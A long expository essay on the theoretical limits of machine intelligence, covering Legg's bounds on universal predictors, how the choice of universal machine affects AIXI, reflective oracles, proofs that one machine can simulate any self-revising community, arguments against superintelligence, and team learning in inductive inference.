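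Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* examines how complex a computable predictor must be to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can succeed on some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence has a million random digits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always says 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. But every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself, because a program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more, so no short program can do this when n is large.

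Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n is enough. Of the programs of at most n bits, some number h print endless sequences. A predictor with h written into it can run all the programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed enough symbols, and then follow one that agrees with the data. From some point on, its predictions are always right. But no program can compute h for every n, since that would give a short predictor of the kind Legg has ruled out. A community that fully understood the design would still need to obtain h.

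Legg's final theorem shows that if a fixed formal theory proves no falsehoods about predictors, then for large enough n it cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, although such predictors exist. A program could search the theory's proofs for such a predictor. The program would be short, because it needs little more than the theory's rules and the number n. If the search succeeded, the program would print a predictor whose complexity is at least about n, which a short program cannot do when n is large. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of theory and universal machine. He concludes that people cannot discover the most powerful learning algorithms mathematically, and that the development of these algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

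This conclusion matters less in practice than it seems to, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to generate. Legg shows that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can print within 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Any sequence that a physical process could produce for long would probably fall in that class. However, this predictor runs all short programs for exponentially many steps, so it is too slow to use. Legg points out that the first part of his argument still applies if computing time counts as part of complexity, since computing a prediction and then outputting its opposite takes barely longer than computing the prediction. A fast predictor therefore always fails on some sequence that can be generated about as quickly, and this version of the result is relevant to real agents.

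### Who chooses the weights?

Switching to a different universal machine can change which agent has the highest Legg-Hutter score, even if Kolmogorov complexity changes by only one bit. Theorists often treat such changes in complexity as harmless because they never exceed a fixed amount. In the toy example, suppose that on a new machine Environment 2 takes one bit to describe and Environment 1 takes two. The agent that was best on the old machine then falls from ¾ to ⅝, and the best agent is now one that presses right first.

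Leike and Hutter's paper on bad universal priors shows how much the choice of machine can matter. They design a machine that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI that starts from these weights will follow the rule for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and will therefore never collect the evidence that breaking the rule is safe. A suitable choice of machine can make an AIXI score almost as badly as possible on the ordinary scale. It can also bring any program, including one that does nothing, very close to the top score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a similar construction that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from ever acting.

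Pure prediction does not have this problem, because a forecaster sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. A bad starting point therefore causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it took, and may never learn what other actions would have led to.

Ranking agents by general intelligence requires choosing how much weight to give each environment. Without weights, one agent would count as superior to another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is superior to any other by that standard. Wherever two agents act differently, one computable environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse.

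In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine affects the ranking. They suggested using only very simple machines and expected that switching between those would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Later work has not found a principled way to pick the machine. One attempt searched for a stable distribution over all machines to identify those that others can imitate easily, but no such distribution exists. Requiring a short translation to and from a reference machine does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference machine, and simulating an ordinary machine on a bad one takes only about ten extra bits when the bad machine's rule holds until the expected reward falls below a thousandth.

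Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, reply that the choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit because it changes complexity only by a constant, but they concede that it may matter in practice. They propose collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximately universal predictor on it. That would work well for prediction, but it does not fully answer the case of the frightened AIXI, which fears actions it never takes. Data from other agents that broke the rule and came to no harm would help only if AIXI treated the data as evidence about itself.

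Another repair is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Exploration can correct a bad starting point, but it may do the agent great harm. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does well on average in every computable environment, whichever universal machine one uses, but only by taking risks that it knows are likely to be disastrous. They add that an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, because it then does as well as any agent could from inside the trap. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had already shown that no universal agent, AIXI included, can in general learn to match an agent that knew its environment from the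 start.

Some critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but argues that there is no good reason to base the environments' weights on Occam's razor. Sterkenburg denies that Solomonoff's theory justifies the razor.

So which agent scores highest depends on the choice of universal machine, which determines which worlds count most. The ceiling for programs depends less on this choice. No program matches AIXI's score, whichever machine is chosen. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine, and Legg's bounds change only by a constant.

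### Agents among equals

AIXI also cannot model a community that includes another AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only worlds that a program can simulate, and AIXI itself is not computable. As Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot regard itself as part of its environment either. Two AIXIs that met would each wrongly treat the other as a computable process, so the theory describes the best possible agent only for a world in which no other agent is its equal.

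A larger set of hypotheses does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if their choices match while the second wins if they differ. If each could calculate the other's choice with certainty and respond to it, the first would copy the second and the second would do the opposite of the first, but no pair of choices allows both.

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proposed in 2015, avoid the contradiction by allowing random answers. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program prints 1 with probability greater than p, it must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. A program could ask whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater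 than one half, and then print 1 only if the answer is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, but if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, so the rules allow a random answer. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one oracle can satisfy all such requirements at once.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein applied this to AIXI in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agents consult a reflective oracle, and their hypotheses include every world that a program with the same oracle can simulate. The agents are themselves such programs, so each agent's hypotheses include worlds containing the others. In the matching game, each can play at random and correctly expect the other to do the same. The paper also proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which puts the construction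 at the same level of difficulty as near-optimal AIXI. A community of programs could approximate such agents, but could not know how close its approximation was at any given moment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, extends this idea. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they treat themselves as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues credit the paper with addressing both gaps in AIXI, since its agents can consider environments that contain other universal agents.

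These repairs give each agent correct probabilities about the others, but David Wolpert proved in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) that certainty is impossible in general. He defines an inference device as anything that someone can set to a question and that then answers yes or no. If people can choose the questions for two devices, A and B, independently, they can ask A whether B will answer yes and ask B whether A will answer no. A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong. A and B therefore cannot both answer every question about each other correctly.

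The proof does not depend on agents being programs, so it still holds if they use oracles, faster hardware or unknown physics. It allows A to predict B perfectly as long as B cannot do the same for A, and it allows both to be right almost all the time. But it follows that in a community whose members can be asked questions independently, at most one member can always predict what every other member will answer.

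## Can a community compute what no single machine can?

No program can reproduce AIXI's choices or decide in every case whether a program halts. No finite group of programs can do either, because one machine can do the work of the whole group.

### One machine in place of many

Suppose a community consists of three programs, A, B and C, that send each other messages. A single machine can store each program's code on its tape, along with its current state, memory and mailbox. The machine runs one step of A, one of B and one of C, delivers any new messages, and starts again. If B builds a fourth program, D, the machine stores it too and includes it from the next round. If C rewrites its own code, the machine replaces the stored code and runs the new version from then on. When the community answers a question, the machine gives the same answer, but later. With a thousand members, each round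 takes at least a thousand steps.

In a real network, messages may arrive in an unpredictable order. If the order doesn't affect the answer, the single machine can process them in any order. If it does, the order is information from outside, and the machine needs the same information to match the community.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general version that covers communities that rewrite their own methods of improvement. Lu describes a community at time t by its complete state s<sub>t</sub>. The state includes the programs that solve tasks, the stored data, the training procedure, the tests for judging new candidates, and the program that proposes improvements. A rule T computes each state from the one before:

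s<sub>t+1</sub> = T(s<sub>t</sub>)

T may consult a resource, A, which can be any declared source of answers. A community decides a task if it gives the correct yes-or-no answer to every input in finite time. Lu proved that a single program with access to A can decide any task that such a community decides. The program computes the starting state, applies T repeatedly until the community finishes, and prints the answer. The community can revise itself any number of times, with no maximum set in advance.

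A community that can change everything about itself, including how it improves, still follows a fixed rule T, because T only has to carry out the community's current instructions. A computer's processor does the same when it runs a program that rewrites itself. So a self-revising community with access to A cannot decide halting for all programs with access to A, because no single program with that access can.

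The proof requires that a program makes all the community's choices. Each yes-or-no question has a trivial program that answers it correctly, so a community that always picked the right program would decide every task. All the difficulty is in picking the right program, so the theorem has to cover how the community selects a solver as well as the solver itself.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reaches a similar conclusion informally. Suppose a program cannot solve problem X. If it could rewrite itself into a program that solves X, rewriting itself and running the result would be a way for the original to solve X, which contradicts the assumption. The argument is sound if "can solve" means solving a problem eventually by any route. Yampolskiy adds that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be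 as capable as its product, which is true only in that same sense. A programmer who spends a year writing a chess program may lose every game against it. In Bostrom's terms, writing the program extended her direct reach, because she can now use it at once, but its abilities were always within her indirect reach.

### Help from outside

Communities also use measurements, documents, teachers and other people's software. Lu proves that if a community with resource A also consults a resource E, one program with access to both can decide everything the community decides. If a program with access to A alone could work out E's answers, E adds nothing to what the community can decide. This is true of a digital language model with fixed parameters, a deterministic rule for choosing words and a time limit for each query, because such a model is a program that always halts. Consulting it may save a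 community a lot of work but will not let it decide a new task.

Access to an oracle would change what the community can compute even if its software stayed the same. An agent that only forwards every question to a halting oracle can decide the halting problem, which even much better software cannot do without the oracle.

A fixed, finite object cannot enable a community to compute something that no single machine can, however the community obtained it. The object might be a library, the weights of a trained network or a list of a billion answers from a halting oracle. A programmer could copy all of it into the text of a program, so a single program can do anything that the object makes possible. With the list, the community could look up whether each of a billion programs halts, but it would still have no general method for deciding whether other programs do.

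However, a little outside information can answer many questions if the set of questions is finite. Suppose the community has a thousand programs and learns how many of them halt, a number that fits into ten bits. It can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and it then knows that the rest never will. The next thousand programs require a new number.

Whether nature contains an oracle is a question for physics. Quantum computers are not oracles, because an ordinary machine can simulate them, though apparently very slowly. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) conclude that quantum technologies show no clear path to superintelligence. Some physicists have studied curved space-times in which a computer could perform infinitely many steps in a finite time, as measured by a suitably placed observer. Such a device could settle the halting problem if it could be built.

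A community that found an oracle could not tell from its answers alone that it was an oracle. Lu proves that any finite record of yes-or-no answers could have come either from a source that a program could replace or from one that no program could. Since the community could not check every answer, it would need some other reason to trust the device, such as a well-tested physical theory of how it works.

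### Coin tosses

A closed community has no source of randomness, but other communities can toss coins. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in 1956 that tossing fair coins does not let machines decide any additional tasks.

Suppose a community that tosses coins answers every question correctly with probability at least two thirds. A machine without a coin can work through both outcomes of the first toss, all four outcomes of the first two, and so on, keeping a running total of the probability of each answer. Eventually, one total exceeds one half, and that answer must be correct because the total for the wrong answer can never exceed one third. The machine therefore always finds the correct answer, although its work may double with every toss it considers.

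A community that tosses a coin forever and writes down the results will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. But producing it does not solve any task, because nobody asked for that particular sequence.

The result also depends on the kind of coin. A biased coin's probability of heads could be a number whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem. A community could toss such a coin enough times to estimate the probability, read off the digits and use the coin as an oracle. For similar reasons, Lu counts an endless random tape as an outside resource rather than part of the machine.

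### Answers that may change

A community could also settle for provisional answers, as in the limit computations that approximate AIXI. When asked whether a program halts, it answers no and starts running the program. If the program ever halts, the community changes its answer to yes. Each answer changes at most once and is eventually correct.

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published an account of such trial-and-error procedures in 1965. These procedures can settle in the limit exactly the problems that a program with a halting oracle can decide, which include some that no ordinary program can decide. A single machine can revise its answers as well as a community can, so this gain does not come from working in a group.

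The difficulty is knowing when to rely on an answer. If the community had a program that always identified, for each question, a moment when the current answer was correct, it could wait for that moment and read off the answer, so the task would be decidable. Lu shows that no program can do this for all trial-and-error procedures, even those that change each answer at most once. A rule such as "accept an answer if it has not changed for ten years" is a program, so it will sometimes accept wrong answers.

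Revision can be nested, so that a procedure settles on an answer only after an endless series of other procedures have each settled on theirs. With each further level of nesting, procedures can solve harder tasks. A community in which some programs improve the programs that improve other programs does not gain this power if every layer finishes its work in a finite time, though it may look nested in the same way. A single ordinary program can then run all the layers, even a thousand of them.

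### Endless members

The simulation argument assumes that the community is finite or that a program generates its members. Lu gives an example in which neither is true. All programs are numbered, and the community has one member for each. Member 5,000 answers yes to everything if program 5,000 halts and no to everything if it doesn't, and the other members follow the same pattern. Each member is a trivial program that always prints the same word. But anyone who wants to know whether program 5,000 halts can ask member 5,000, so the community as a whole decides the halting problem.

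The community's knowledge is all in its membership list, which gives the kind of member in each place. No program can print the complete list, and any finite part of it settles only finitely many cases. To exceed the limits of a single machine this way, a community would need infinitely many members and something other than a program to choose them correctly.

A lineage in which only one member is alive at a time, each replacing the last, may also compute as a whole something that no program can, if no program determines the changes between generations.

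### Minds that evolve without a program

Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist at the Czech Academy of Sciences, applied this idea to evolving minds. Wiedermann, in *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?*, includes living things, networks such as the Internet, and people together with their instruments. He later developed the idea into an argument against superintelligence, which runs as follows:

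1. **Thinking is information processing.** A finite mind can be in only finitely many configurations. It is therefore equivalent to a finite transducer, a device that repeatedly reads a symbol, sends one out and changes its state.
2. **Minds evolve.** An evolving system is an endless sequence of transducers, each of which keeps some of the states of its predecessor. Accidents and evolutionary pressure may determine the changes, so no program need be able to generate the sequence.
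3. **Evolving systems can do more than Turing machines.** In theory, some of them can solve the halting problem.
4. **There is no highest level.** The more uncomputable information a system receives, the more problems it can solve, so these systems form infinite hierarchies.
5. **Human-level intelligence has an upper bound.** It lies at or below a level of difficulty that logicians call Σ<sub>2</sub>.
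6. **More computing power does not overcome problems at that level.** Some grow harder faster than any computable increase in speed or memory.

Wiedermann concludes that future machines will solve problems much faster and more reliably than people, but will not solve any that are beyond the human mind in principle.

The claim that evolving systems can solve the halting problem comes from an equivalence with Turing machines that receive advice. Advice is extra information that depends only on how much input the machine has read, not on its content. For programs of a given length, the advice can be the one that runs longest before halting. The machine runs that program and counts its steps, then runs the program being tested for the same number of steps. If the tested program has not halted by then, it never will. This resembles the trick with the thousand programs, except that someone must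 supply correct advice for every length.

The equivalence shows that suitable systems exist as mathematical objects, but not how anyone could obtain one. Wiedermann concedes this, and Yampolskiy gives it as the reason nobody could build such machines in practice. The systems rely on uncomputable elements from outside, as Wiedermann noted in his earlier survey. Any actual lineage has gone through only finitely many changes at any time, and a program could contain a record of them all. No finite history could therefore show that evolution has enabled a lineage to compute what no single machine can.

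A Σ<sub>2</sub> question asks whether there is some x such that, for every y, a condition that a program can check holds. "Are there only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by two?" has this form, because it asks whether there is a number beyond which no such pair occurs. Wiedermann places humans at or below this level partly because Roger Penrose suggested that human minds might be able to answer questions of this form. Wiedermann also describes a machine that switches between red and green states, as a person might waver between rejecting and accepting an answer. A set is Σ<sub>2</sub> exactly when some such machine eventually stays green for every member of the set and for nothing else.

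We cannot place human intelligence very precisely from either consideration. An analogy with wavering does not show that people have the red-green machine's abilities. Mathematicians who solve one hard problem have not shown that they could solve every problem of that kind, and a program can also find individual proofs by searching. Σ<sub>2</sub> is also only an upper bound, and ordinary programs are well below it.

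Wiedermann uses the busy beaver problem to illustrate how difficult these tasks are. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states can take, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. With five states, the answer is 47,176,870. One machine with six states takes more than 10<sup>2879</sup> steps. The answer grows faster than any computable function of k, so even exponential growth in computing power soon becomes inadequate.

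The argument is correct that faster machines will not make undecidable tasks decidable. This follows from the fact that one machine can simulate any community. As Bostrom noted, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything computable, so no program can solve a problem that this person could not. But this limit makes superintelligence impossible only if the word means solving problems that people could not solve even with unlimited time. Genewein and colleagues define it as outperforming tens of thousands of experts, which requires no new kind of computation.

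### Can machines build something above their own level?

Selmer Bringsjord bases another argument on computational levels. In *The Singularity*, his reply to critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion, Chalmers describes Bringsjord as arguing that systems at the level of Turing machines can never create systems above that level. By this argument, a series of AI systems that starts with an ordinary computer could never reach far more than human intelligence.

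Lu's theorem proves the claim about levels for a closed community of programs. A community that can act on the physical world may have more options. Chalmers points out that a program could produce computable instructions that lead, through outside physical processes, to the assembly of a machine that is not computable. This works only if nature contains suitable processes, which would then count as an outside resource.

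The step from levels to intelligence is weaker. Chalmers observes that if humans are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. That level includes an enormous range of intelligence, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it.

Bringsjord also argues that humans are already above the Turing level and that AI is confined to it. Arguments that humans are above it often go back to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who based his on Gödel's first theorem in 1961. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out his reasoning. If a human mind were equivalent to some formal system M, there would be a true sentence G(M) that M cannot prove. Humans can recognize that G(M) is true, so the mind can do something that M cannot. The same would hold for any other formal system, so Lucas concludes that the mind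 is not a formal system. Penrose later developed a version about whether particular computations halt.

The weak step is the claim that humans can recognize that G(M) is true. They can if they know that M is consistent. But if M contains enough arithmetic, M can also prove that if M is consistent, then G(M) is true. By Gödel's second theorem, M cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Lucas would therefore have to know that a complete description of his own mathematical thinking is consistent. That is much harder to be sure of than the consistency of the usual axioms of arithmetic, because the system would have to reproduce a whole mind, including its mistakes, and nobody has ever written it down. Able logicians have sometimes trusted axioms that turned out to be contradictory. A mind could be equivalent to a machine without being able to tell which machine, or whether that machine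 is consistent.

One can construct a similar sentence for a person. Other people can see that "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Few would conclude that other people have a higher kind of mind than he does.

Chalmers also thinks that the Gödelian arguments fail. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, observes that no argument that cognition is uncomputable has won the general acceptance that the halting problem proof has. This is evidence about the state of the debate, but it doesn't prove that minds are computable.

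If Lucas were right, a community with human members would have abilities that no program has, and the limit on its intelligence would be higher. Chalmers points out that this would not confine AI to the lower limit. If humans are natural systems, the uncomputable processes their thinking depends on must exist in nature, and there is no obvious reason why engineers could not use them too.

### Room below the ceiling

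A laptop with unlimited time and memory has the same limit on what it can compute as a planet full of supercomputers. A problem counts as computable whether solving it takes a second or longer than the age of the universe, so two communities can share this limit and still differ in nearly everything that people care about.

The ceiling also doesn't prevent a community from improving forever. Lu describes an agent that can decide some computable task, but only slowly. Suppose the task is to determine whether a number is prime. The agent works out the answer for 0, then for 1, then for 2, and stores each answer in a table, where it can look it up at once. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows without end, although it could have answered each of them from the start, given enough time. Lu therefore denies that the theorem makes revision unproductive or limits the number of useful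 improvements.

A community can make endless progress even on the halting problem. It can keep a list of programs that it has proved will run forever, adding more as it finds new proofs. If its methods are sound, every entry will be correct. The list can keep growing, but some programs that run forever will never appear on it.

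## Can a team learn what none of its members can?

One machine can simulate any finite community of programs, so a community that has to agree on a single answer can't answer anything that the machine couldn't. But if a team counts as successful whenever at least one of its members is right, it can learn things that no single learner can, and for every finite team there is a larger one that can learn more.

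### Learning in the limit

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a model in which a program, the learner, must identify a computable function f that gives a whole number for each input 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner reads f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on in order, and from time to time outputs a program as its guess. It succeeds if it changes its guess only finitely many times and the final guess computes f for every input. It does not have to signal which guess is final, so this is a case of computation in the limit. In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) compare the learner to a physicist who infers a law from a growing list of measurements and replaces it when a new measurement contradicts it.

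Learning one function is trivial, because a program can make the same correct guess every time. The theory is therefore about classes of functions, and a learner learns a class if it succeeds on every function in it. A class is easy to learn if a program can list candidates that cover the whole class and each candidate always halts. The learner then guesses the first candidate on the list that agrees with the data so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the first correct one eventually disagrees with the data, so the learner reaches a correct candidate and stays there.

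### Two classes and their union

The standard example of a team's advantage uses two classes, each of which has a very simple learner.

The first class contains the functions that are zero from some point on, such as 3, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, .... The learner always guesses that only zeros will follow the values it has seen. It changes its guess only when it sees a nonzero value, and each function has finitely many of those.

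The second class contains the self-describing functions. A function is self-describing if its first value is the code number of a program that computes it. The learner reads the first value and guesses that program forever. A standard theorem lets a programmer write a program that uses its own code number. Zeugmann and Zilles use it to show that every computable function has a self-describing copy, which first gives the code number of a program for the copy and then gives all the values of the original.

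Blum and Blum (1975), in *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference*, proved that no single learner can learn both classes, a result that theorists call the non-union theorem. It has a short proof, which like Putnam's argument builds data to defeat a given learner:

1. Suppose that a learner L succeeds on every function that is eventually zero. Write a program, e, whose first value is its own code number.
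2. Let e work out what L would guess if all the following values were zeros. A function that continues with zeros forever is in the first class, so at some point L must guess a program that gives 0 as the next value. Let e search for such a point. It has to check many points in parallel, because a wrong guess may be a program that runs forever.
3. Let e output zeros up to that point and then a 1. L's guess at that point was therefore wrong.
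4. Let e repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

The function that e computes is self-describing, and L guesses wrongly infinitely often on it, so L never settles on a correct program. Any learner that learns the first class therefore fails on some function in the second. But a team of the two simple learners covers both classes, because for every function in either class, at least one member is right.

A single machine can run both members, but it has to choose between their guesses. It could follow the program named by the first value until the data contradict it, and then switch to guessing zeros. That works if the program gives a wrong value, because the machine will eventually detect the error. But if the program instead runs forever on some input, the data never contradict it and the machine never switches. With a halting oracle, one learner could avoid this problem and learn every computable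 function, by going through all programs in order and guessing the first one that halts with the right value on every input checked so far.

### Larger teams and random learners

*The power of pluralism for automatic program synthesis* (Smith, 1982) extended the result to larger teams. For every n, there is a class of functions that a team of n + 1 can learn, with at least one member right about each function, but that no team of n can. In one proof, each function in the class begins with n + 1 clues, each the code number of a program that prints numbers. At least one of these programs prints only finitely many numbers, the largest of which is the code number of a program for the function. Each member runs the program for a different clue and guesses the largest number it has printed so far. No team of n can learn this class, even if its members may get finitely many values wrong.

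It follows that no finite team can learn every computable function, because if one could, no larger team could learn more. An infinite team can count as learning them all without reading any data. Member 1 always guesses program 1, member 2 always guesses program 2, and so on, so for every computable function some member is right from the start. A team can therefore have a member who is right without having learned anything.

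Pitt (1984), in *Characterization of Probabilistic Inference*, studied single learners that make random choices. Such a learner can imitate a team of n by copying a member picked at random, and it then succeeds with probability at least 1/n whenever some member is right. Pitt also proved the converse: if a random learner succeeds on every function in a class with probability greater than 1/(n + 1), then some team of n ordinary learners can learn the class. The classes that random learners can learn therefore change only when the required probability of success falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A random learner that must succeed 51 per cent of the time can learn no class that an ordinary learner can't. Lowering the requirement to 50 per cent adds new classes, including the union above, but lowering it further to 34 per cent adds none.

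Pitt and Smith (1987), in *Probability and plurality for aggregations of learning machines*, considered teams in which more than one member has to succeed. A team of n that needs m successes can learn exactly what a team of n/m members, rounded down, can learn with one success. For example, a team of ten that needs three successes is equivalent to a team of three that needs one. If a majority has to succeed, n/m is less than 2 and rounds down to 1, so the team has no advantage over a single learner.

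*Aggregating Inductive Expertise* (Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, 1986) gives a procedure that shows why one learner can easily replace a team when most of its members succeed. A laboratory director receives theories from three scientists, at least two of whom will eventually settle on a correct one. She picks two scientists and keeps them until one of them changes theory or their theories give different values for the same input, then moves on to another pair. She compares outputs because the scientists may express the same theory in different ways, and no general method can recognize that two theories are equivalent. Once two successful scientists have settled, she would never drop that pair if she picked it, so she eventually stays with some pair. Her own theory runs both of the pair's programs and uses whichever output comes first.

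At most one of the three scientists is wrong, so at least one of the two programs is correct and gives an output for every input. The other may never halt on some inputs, but any output it does give matches the correct program's, so the director's theory is correct too.

What a team can learn depends on the kind of data. Jain and Sharma, in *Computational Limits on Team Identification of Languages*, study learners that see examples of the strings in a language but are never told which strings don't belong to it. In that setting, a team of four in which two must succeed can learn more than a team of two in which one must succeed. Ambainis, in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, reports that an ordinary learner can replace one that makes random choices only if the probability of success is above 2/3, so a team of three in which two must succeed keeps an advantage over a single ordinary learner.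 Jain and Sharma suspect that teams and random learners differ here because the data lack negative examples, since the two match when the data include them.

### Learners that may answer only once

Gold also considered learners that read as many values as they like and then give one final answer. One class of functions contains the function that is always zero and every function that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A learner that can change its guess can learn this class, but a learner with only one answer can't. If it answers "always zero" after seeing some number of zeros, the 1 may still come later, and if it waits forever for a 1, it fails on the function that is always zero. A team of two succeeds if one member answers "always zero" at once and the other waits for a 1.

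No oracle that answers questions about programs would help the single learner here, because the missing information is in data that have not yet arrived. According to Ambainis, Martin Kummer proved that lowering the required share of successes to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on still brings gains, whatever oracle the learners can consult. A halting oracle removes all the gains from shares between these values.

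Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1979 that learners that make random choices and give only one answer can learn more than ordinary ones once the required probability of success drops to 2/3. They can learn still more at 3/5, at 4/7, and at each later step in an endless sequence that approaches 1/2. A team of three in which two must succeed can therefore learn more than a single learner, even though two is a majority.

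In *Probabilistic and Team PFIN-type Learning*, Ambainis analyses a restricted version in which every answer must be a program that always halts. He represents the possible functions as paths through a tree that forks wherever the next values can differ, and an answer can follow only one branch at each fork. At every point on a path, the required number of members must have given answers that agree with the data so far.

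With a single fork, a lone learner has to answer before reaching it, and the function may then take the other branch. In a team of three that needs two successes, two members answer before the fork, each choosing a different branch. One of them will be right whichever branch the function takes, and the third member can then choose that branch too.

If every path has two forks, a team of four can keep two answers correct in the same way, with the third member answering after the first fork and the fourth after the second. A team of two that needs one success can fail, because the function may take the branch that the first member did not choose, and the same can happen to the second member's answer at the next fork. The team of four avoids this because it has two answers to divide between the two branches. A team that needs two successes out of four can therefore learn more than one that needs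 one out of two, which Ambainis calls a surprising discovery. Four out of eight is as good as two out of four, whereas three out of six is no better than one out of two.

Below 1/2, the thresholds soon become hard to find. Without the restriction on answers, the next ones are 24/49, 20/41, 18/37 and 17/35, and the full proof for the range down to 12/25 takes more than 100 pages. Ambainis therefore studied the order of the thresholds instead of looking for each one. For the restricted version, he proved that every increasing sequence of thresholds is finite, so ordinals, which extend counting past the finite, can describe their order from 1 downwards.

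| Thresholds above | Arrangement, from 1 downwards | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | One endless sequence | ω |
| 4/9 | Two endless sequences, one after the other | 2ω |
| 2/5 | An endless sequence of endless sequences | ω<sup>2</sup> |
| 1/3 | The limit of ω, ω<sup>2</sup>, ω<sup>3</sup> and so on | ω<sup>ω</sup> |
| 0 | The limit of ω, ω<sup>ω</sup>, ω<sup>ω<sup>ω</sup></sup> and so on | ε<sub>0</sub> |

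A program can still determine whether any two given probabilities let learners of this restricted kind learn the same classes. Without the restriction, the thresholds are at least as complicated, and Ambainis's survey describes their overall structure as an open problem.

### Which member is right?

In the team that covers both of the original classes, no program can always identify a member who is right. If one could, it could adopt that member's guesses and learn both classes by itself, which the non-union theorem rules out. Even a program that only has to predict the next value each time, and may follow either member or neither, will make infinitely many errors on some function in one of the two classes. The same proof shows this, with the program's predictions in place of L's guesses.

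A correct majority lets the director form a correct theory, but it does not solve this problem. Osherson and colleagues describe three scientists, at least two of whom are right about each function in a certain set. Every program that picks one of their current theories still fails on some function in that set. One scientist always guesses that no more 1s will appear. The other two guess the programs whose codes are the function's first and second values. Someone who knows how the director chooses can construct a function that defeats her method. If the director picks the first scientist's theory, the next value is 1. If she picks one of the others, the next value is 0, and the program she picked gives no output for that input until she switches. She therefore either keeps changing her choice forever or settles on a theory that leaves some values out.

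Whether a team knows what one of its members knows depends on what the team can do with that knowledge. Suppose someone asks for the millionth value of the function. The team of two may give two different answers, and the person asking can't tell which to believe. The director can eventually answer every such question correctly, although she may never find out which of her scientists was right. It seems fair to say that her laboratory knows the function, while the team of two only includes a member with a correct program.

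Even a successful single learner can never verify that it has settled on the right program, but anyone who always relies on its latest guess will rely on a wrong one only finitely many times. No program for using the team of two can guarantee this.

Jain and Sharma describe situations in which it doesn't matter which member of a team is right. In one, several learners receive radio signals from an alien species, and each replies in the language as it understands it. One correct learner is enough to establish contact. Jain and Sharma acknowledge that they ignore the harm the other learners' messages might do, for example if the words for a baby milk factory in one language mean an ammunition store in another. In practice, a sensible reply from the aliens would also help to show which learner had understood them, but a closed community would receive no such reply.

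### How well the model fits research groups

The textbook chapter *Team and Probabilistic Learning* motivates the model by observing that scientific work is seldom done by one person and that it succeeds if at least one scientist does. Unlike real researchers, members of the model's teams never talk to each other. Messages would not enable a team of programs to learn any more classes, because each member could run copies of all the others and work out what they would say. Real colleagues talk partly because they can't simulate each other this way, and partly because talking saves them time.

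A bigger difference is that researchers can choose their experiments, while Gold's learner has to take the values in the order they come. *Learning via Queries with Teams and Anomalies* (Gasarch, Kinber and colleagues, 1995) studies learners that can ask questions and teams of learners. Allowing questions and adding learners both increase what is learnable, but they make very different things learnable, so a larger team is not simply a substitute for better questions. Real measurements also contain errors, and real projects have deadlines, whereas the model only requires a learner to succeed eventually.

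The non-union theorem may limit very little in practice, although Jain and Sharma consider it a fundamental limitation on general-purpose learning machines. Physical processes probably produce only sequences that Legg's fixed predictor can learn. A single learner could also identify the laws behind those sequences by working down a list of programs and stopping each calculation at a time limit. A team can identify more than a single learner only if no time limit that a program can calculate in advance is long enough for all the laws the team might be looking for. Otherwise, dividing a long list of candidates among researchers would only help them finish sooner.

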